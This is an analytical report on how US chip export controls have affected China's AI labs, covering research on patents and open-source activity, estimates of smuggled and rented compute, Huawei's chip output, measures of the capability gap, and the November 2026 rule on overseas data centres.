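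*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) followed 2,891 publicly traded Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023 and compared those that came under the Entity List, directly or through related companies, with the rest. Unlike Cao and colleagues, it found that sanctioned firms filed more patents after sanctions. Both papers found that patent quality fell, and their different samples and years may explain why they disagree on the number of patents.

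### What patents measure

A patent application shows that a company wants legal protection for an idea, which may or may not be useful. Applications are an especially unreliable sign of useful innovation in China because local governments long subsidized them. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* found that patent quality fell mainly at state-owned companies and in fields that industrial policy did not favour.

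Liu and colleagues found that patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also increased, which makes it unlikely that firms were merely copying foreign technology. But an original invention can still be trivial. Cao and colleagues counted how often later patents cited each patent within three years, adjusting for field, year and patent office. Sanctioned firms did worse on this measure, which is a better guide to technical importance.

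None of these measures captures the efficiency methods DeepSeek is famous for. The company described latent attention and its other methods in public papers, and their value depends on how much compute they save. A patent study could miss a tenfold saving in training compute while counting dozens of minor circuit-board changes.

### China's open AI research after 2022

Jin and colleagues come closest to studying the chip controls and AI directly. Besides research topics, they examined how often developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, "forked" projects, or copied them into their own accounts. They compared the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week among developers they associate with China, and by 0.012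 among those they associate with the United States.

The main problem is that they identified countries by time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records events in Greenwich time, so the "Chinese" group includes forks made during the entire European working day and the morning on the American East Coast. Comparing language-model projects with other software helps remove ordinary daily patterns, but the "Chinese" group still includes European developers.

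The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of the December 2024 rule from that of DeepSeek's V3, which was released within five weeks of it. A strong open model gives developers everywhere a reason to copy, or fork, code. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American chipmaking and did not cut off Chinese labs' supply. Even a real increase in forking would show interest in open software rather than gains in AI efficiency.

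The evidence on research topics is more relevant but has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues counted contributions to papers on efficiency, subtracted the American count from the Chinese one, and tracked the change since the third quarter of 2022. They call the result relative research emphasis, but it compares numbers of contributions, not shares of each country's AI research. If contributions on efficiency grew from 100 to 200 in China and from 100 to 150 in the United States, in line with each country's AI research as a whole, the gap would rise by 50 although neither country had changed its priorities. Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese AI research grew much faster than American AI research, so the published trend may not reflect any shift toward efficiency.

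Dividing each count by the country's total AI output would be an easy improvement. The data also begin only in 2022, which leaves less than a year to establish the trend before the October controls. Jin and colleagues say only that the controls are "associated with" these changes, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

A convincing test would compare Chinese AI labs that lost a lot of access to chips with labs that lost little, and measure how much compute each needed to reach a given capability before and after the rules. There are few such labs, and most keep their training compute secret. The existing work on compute shows that labs can invent efficient methods with limited chips, but not that the limits caused them to. Liu and colleagues show that controls can cause companies to spend more on research and file more patents, but they studied other goods and an older rule.

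## Outcomes: chip supply, the capability gap and the tightening of 2026

After the 2007 controls on other goods, Chinese companies spent more on research but sold less. The comparable test for AI is how China's frontier developers have fared as a group: how much compute they had, how close their models came to American ones, and what happened when the United States tightened the rules in November 2026.

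### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies can import chips legally, buy Chinese ones, smuggle in restricted ones or rent chips in other countries. Researchers add these up in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

Legal imports have mattered less since the US halted H20 sales in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and China's share had been falling.

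Using indictments and investigative reports, Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

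| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad | About 900,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) |

The first figure follows from Epoch AI's remark that documented smuggling equals about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. The figure for rented chips is what remains of ChinaTalk's total, so it is very uncertain. On these numbers, smuggled and rented chips make up slightly more than half of China's compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts them at almost half.

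Renting chips was a legal way around the controls until November 2026. One large supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose customers included Alibaba. Grunewald reports that it had spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers. US authorities have also investigated it over suspected smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian trading companies.

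Trade statistics support the larger estimates of smuggling. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). SemiAnalysis found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, with China reporting 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

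That mismatch alone proves little. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips would do more computation with the same power. The estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026, and it relies partly on private data.

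It is unclear whether smuggling is growing. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports one researcher's view that it peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, although smugglers may just have become better at hiding it. But Nanos and colleagues found that the average price of the suspicious servers jumped in 2026, which suggests that more of them contained AI chips.

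### What the leaks do to both sides' arguments

The leaks weaken the claim that the controls failed to slow China down. Chinese labs built good models while smugglers and foreign data centres supplied perhaps half of the country's compute, so their success doesn't show how they would have done without those chips.

The leaks also weaken the claim that scarcity forced Chinese labs to be efficient. Anyone who counts only the legal chips will overestimate how much the labs achieved through clever methods, because some of their results came from uncounted hardware.

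When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many observers concluded that China had almost caught up. Moonshot seems to have come close to the frontier partly by building a bigger model on better chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any recent flagship from Zhipu or DeepSeek. The US government says that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

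Leaky controls can still encourage efficiency because they work somewhat like a tax. EconoTimes reports that controlled chips have become more expensive inside China. A lab that pays extra for every chip has a reason to save compute, even if it can find all the chips it can afford.

### Huawei and the limits of domestic supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1% to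 2% of American production.

Huawei has also depended on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half use slower memory.

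If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI roughly estimates Huawei's output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in an optimistic scenario for 2030. That would be a huge increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers at home. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that they supplied 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. These figures come from a minor news site, but the shift they show is consistent with Nvidia's complaints about losing the Chinese market.

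More customers don't help Huawei much in the short run, though, because it can't make enough chips for the buyers it already has. It offered DeepSeek only 16,000, for example. The main bottlenecks are HBM and advanced chip manufacturing. The US restricts exports of both HBM and the machines needed for the most advanced manufacturing, so its policy makes Chinese chips harder to produce while increasing demand for them.

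Chinese chips are more competitive for inference than for training. Epoch AI calculates that one version of Huawei's Ascend 950, if priced at about $20,000, may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

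Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

### The capability gap since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each AI model. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

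On this measure, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, and never fell below four months. It was about eight months at the end of 2025, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

The gap narrowed in early 2026. Epoch AI found that from January to May the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. American models had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

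The same data can give a longer lag. The open models scored an average of eight points lower, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, which makes the gap nearly seven months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains why such estimates differ. Progress comes in jumps as companies release new models, so matching a Chinese model to the nearest American one above or below it misstates the gap in one direction or the other. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare those.

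The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. The US testing centre CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, including some that are hard for companies to train for because they are not public.

On three mathematics competitions, V4-Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. It scored 460 points lower overall on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

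CAISI also found that V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall score, on five of seven tests. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The smallest estimates of the gap then came with Kimi K3. It trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed, while Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But K3 was only slightly cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at an average of $0.94 per task compared with $1.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

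The lag is also near its shortest on the day of a Chinese release, because it grows again whenever an American lab releases a better model.

The newest figures express the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. A small percentage gap can still represent months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the eight-point gap of early 2026 was about 5% of the leading score and amounted to four to seven months.

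### The lag and the compute ratio together

The American advantage in compute grew from about threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold by early 2026, by Azhar and Petrovic's figures, even as the capability gap narrowed. EconoTimes cites a tracker's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, a ratio of seven to one.

The table shows how far China would lag if compute were the only difference, assuming effective compute at the frontier grows 13.8-fold a year, as in the CSIS figures.

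| | 2023 to mid-2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American compute relative to Chinese | About 3 times | 7 to 8 times |
| Lag that this ratio alone would cause | 5 months | 9 months |
| Lag on Epoch AI's index | Up to 14 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Lag according to CAISI | No figure | 8 months |

Chinese labs went from performing much worse than their compute would predict to performing as well as predicted or somewhat better. This fits the backfire argument, but there are other explanations. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot existed before 2023, and new labs can improve quickly by copying what others have already worked out. Distillation also helped the Chinese labs. If CAISI's estimate is right, their performance in 2026 is close to what their compute would predict.

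The comparison also allows a rough estimate of how far extra compute would have narrowed the gap. At a growth rate of 13.8-fold a year, doubling a lab's compute moves it ahead by about three months. With twice as much compute and the same efficiency, Chinese labs would have been one to four months behind on Epoch AI's index in early 2026, instead of four to seven. No one knows how much more compute they would have had without the restrictions, because Chinese companies also invested less.

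### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). It came out during a scandal over Megaspeed. Four days after the rule took effect, the US added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List.

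According to Morrison Foerster, the rule now requires a company to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold for "significant" is a combined processing score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, and data centres that work together as one system count as one. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s for V3 would have scored almost three times the limit. Chinese companies can still rent small numbers of chips without triggering the rule, but far too few to train a leading model.

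The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. It tightens the checks that chip factories must make on designers, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made abroad.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Existing services had not yet reached this deadline in November, so most of the effects reported that month were reactions to an expected loss of compute. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

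### The first effects

Suppliers reacted almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused related loans.

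The Business Times reports that the cost of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as some Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. This 7% fall could have other causes, but together with the higher chip prices inside China, it suggests that compute was shifting away from Chinese buyers.

The rule's effect on the AI companies themselves is harder to judge, because several of their problems began before it or have not happened yet.

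| Reported effect | Timing | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu misses its November date for GLM-5.5 | The delay began before the rule | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Possible | The rule |
| Moonshot's major releases come 12 months or more apart, up from six | Possible | Complete loss of overseas compute |
| Tencent delays its next model | Announced in November | US chip restrictions |
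| Alibaba's cloud business grows more slowly until 2028 | Forecast in November | US chip restrictions |
| DeepSeek limits free use | Reported in November | Scarce compute |

Sources told The Business Times that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late before the latest restrictions, although EconoTimes cites reporting that blamed the restrictions for the delay. Zhipu had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but one of the sources said the rule could prevent that.

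The longer interval between Moonshot's models is a worst case, since the company could keep some overseas compute if its suppliers obtained licences or stayed below the threshold. If the interval doubled from six months to 12, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That alone would add about three months to its average lag, unless each new model brought a bigger improvement.

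Tencent and Alibaba are more important than the startups to the sector as a whole because they have far more money. If companies that can afford the chips have to slow down, lack of capital is not the whole explanation. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, made the link to export controls. EconoTimes doesn't say whether Tencent's announcement came before or after the rule. Alibaba also said it would train its next model on Chinese chips, which will be a good test of how far those chips have come.

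*The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes DeepSeek's limits on free users, which are daily caps, a maximum message length and an end to very long conversations. DeepSeek had started charging more at peak times months before the rule, so the rule can't have created its shortage, though it may have worsened it. DeepSeek is known for efficient inference, but it still could not serve everyone who wanted to use its models.

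Zhipu's GLM-5.4 may be a more constructive response to scarcity. The company says the model matches others about three to four times its size. If so, Zhipu can run it on fewer chips because it needs much less memory. Zhipu released it four days after the rule took effect, too soon for the rule to have prompted the work, though earlier shortages could have. The company is also still trying to finish the much larger GLM-5.5, so it evidently doesn't see efficiency as a replacement for scale.

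Sun expects Zhipu and Moonshot to suffer most. She thinks DeepSeek could be better placed because it has focused on efficient design and has used Huawei chips for some of its training and inference. If she is right, efficiency softens the effect of the restrictions, but this does not show that the restrictions made DeepSeek stronger.

### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, compares two possible directions for American policy. Under a "transactional" approach, the US would let Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it would restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200. Rhodium Group calculates how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in each case. The last column below converts its 2030 figures into months of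 progress, assuming the same growth rate as before and equal efficiency.

| US policy | China's chip production | Compute gap in 2027 | Compute gap in 2030 | Equivalent lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 times | 5 times | 7 months |
| Transactional | Grows quickly | 7 times | 3 times | 5 months |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 12 times | 17 times | 13 months |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 12 times | 5 times | 7 months |

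Strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the gap depends mainly on Chinese chip production, which supporters of the backfire argument expect the restrictions to help.

We can test that argument with the scenarios if we generously assume that Chinese chip production grows quickly under strict US enforcement and slowly otherwise. China would then face a fivefold gap in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would give China no advantage by 2030, and China would have had much less compute for several years before then. It could gain an advantage later if its factories kept expanding.

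If Chinese chip production would grow quickly under either policy, strict enforcement leaves China with a fivefold gap instead of a threefold one. Epoch AI's work on Huawei suggests that rapid growth would be difficult under both. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is most likely, because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House varies.

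### What China gained and lost

The restrictions have probably helped Chinese memory makers. CXMT, the largest, was starting only about 5,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month for HBM at the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis expects it to start 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. With foreign HBM restricted, CXMT can sell everything it makes to Chinese chip designers. But those designers would have been better supplied if they could have kept buying from South Korea.

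State support is harder to attribute to the restrictions. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that tighter curbs reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own chips. But the Chinese government set up a national chip industry fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. It has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington would allow. Beijing seems willing to give up some compute now to build its own industry, and might have done so to some extent without American pressure.

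Chinese engineers say the restrictions have strengthened their resolve. In a July 2026 interview described in The Star's *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face*, Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, called on Chinese chipmakers and AI developers to work together to overcome foreign sanctions. He said DeepSeek had looked for new model designs because it had limited computing power, and compared Chinese AI developers to people making the most of a cramped flat while their rivals live in a villa. Huawei now designs its chips to suit such efficient models.

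Liao is well placed to observe the industry, but his company profits when Chinese labs can't buy from Nvidia. His comparison also assigns the villa to the rivals, and he said that Chinese designers have to accept more complexity to use less compute.

Epoch AI describes how this cooperation could build on itself. Labs short of chips have a strong reason to tune their software closely to the hardware. As they use Huawei chips more, they find problems that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips more useful to the next lab. Nvidia gained much of its software advantage through similar work with American AI companies. But Huawei's software is still years behind, and Chinese labs choose Nvidia when they can.

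The losses are more immediate. A shortage of chips limits how large a model Chinese labs can train, how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. Labs that don't add computing capacity also fall behind those that do. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity the world adds is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's production, measured in chips, is growing only 1.9-fold in 2026, so the company is probably falling behind even as it expands.

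Most of the gains would arrive around 2030 or later, so their value depends on how quickly AI advances before then. Rhodium Group identifies this as the central disagreement in American policy. One side, which includes Anthropic, expects that AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors and that the country ahead at that point may gain a decisive lead. In that case, a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2030 could come too late. The other side, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects AI to develop more gradually and warns that tighter controls will help China make its own chips sooner. If AI does develop gradually, China has more time to recover what it has lost.
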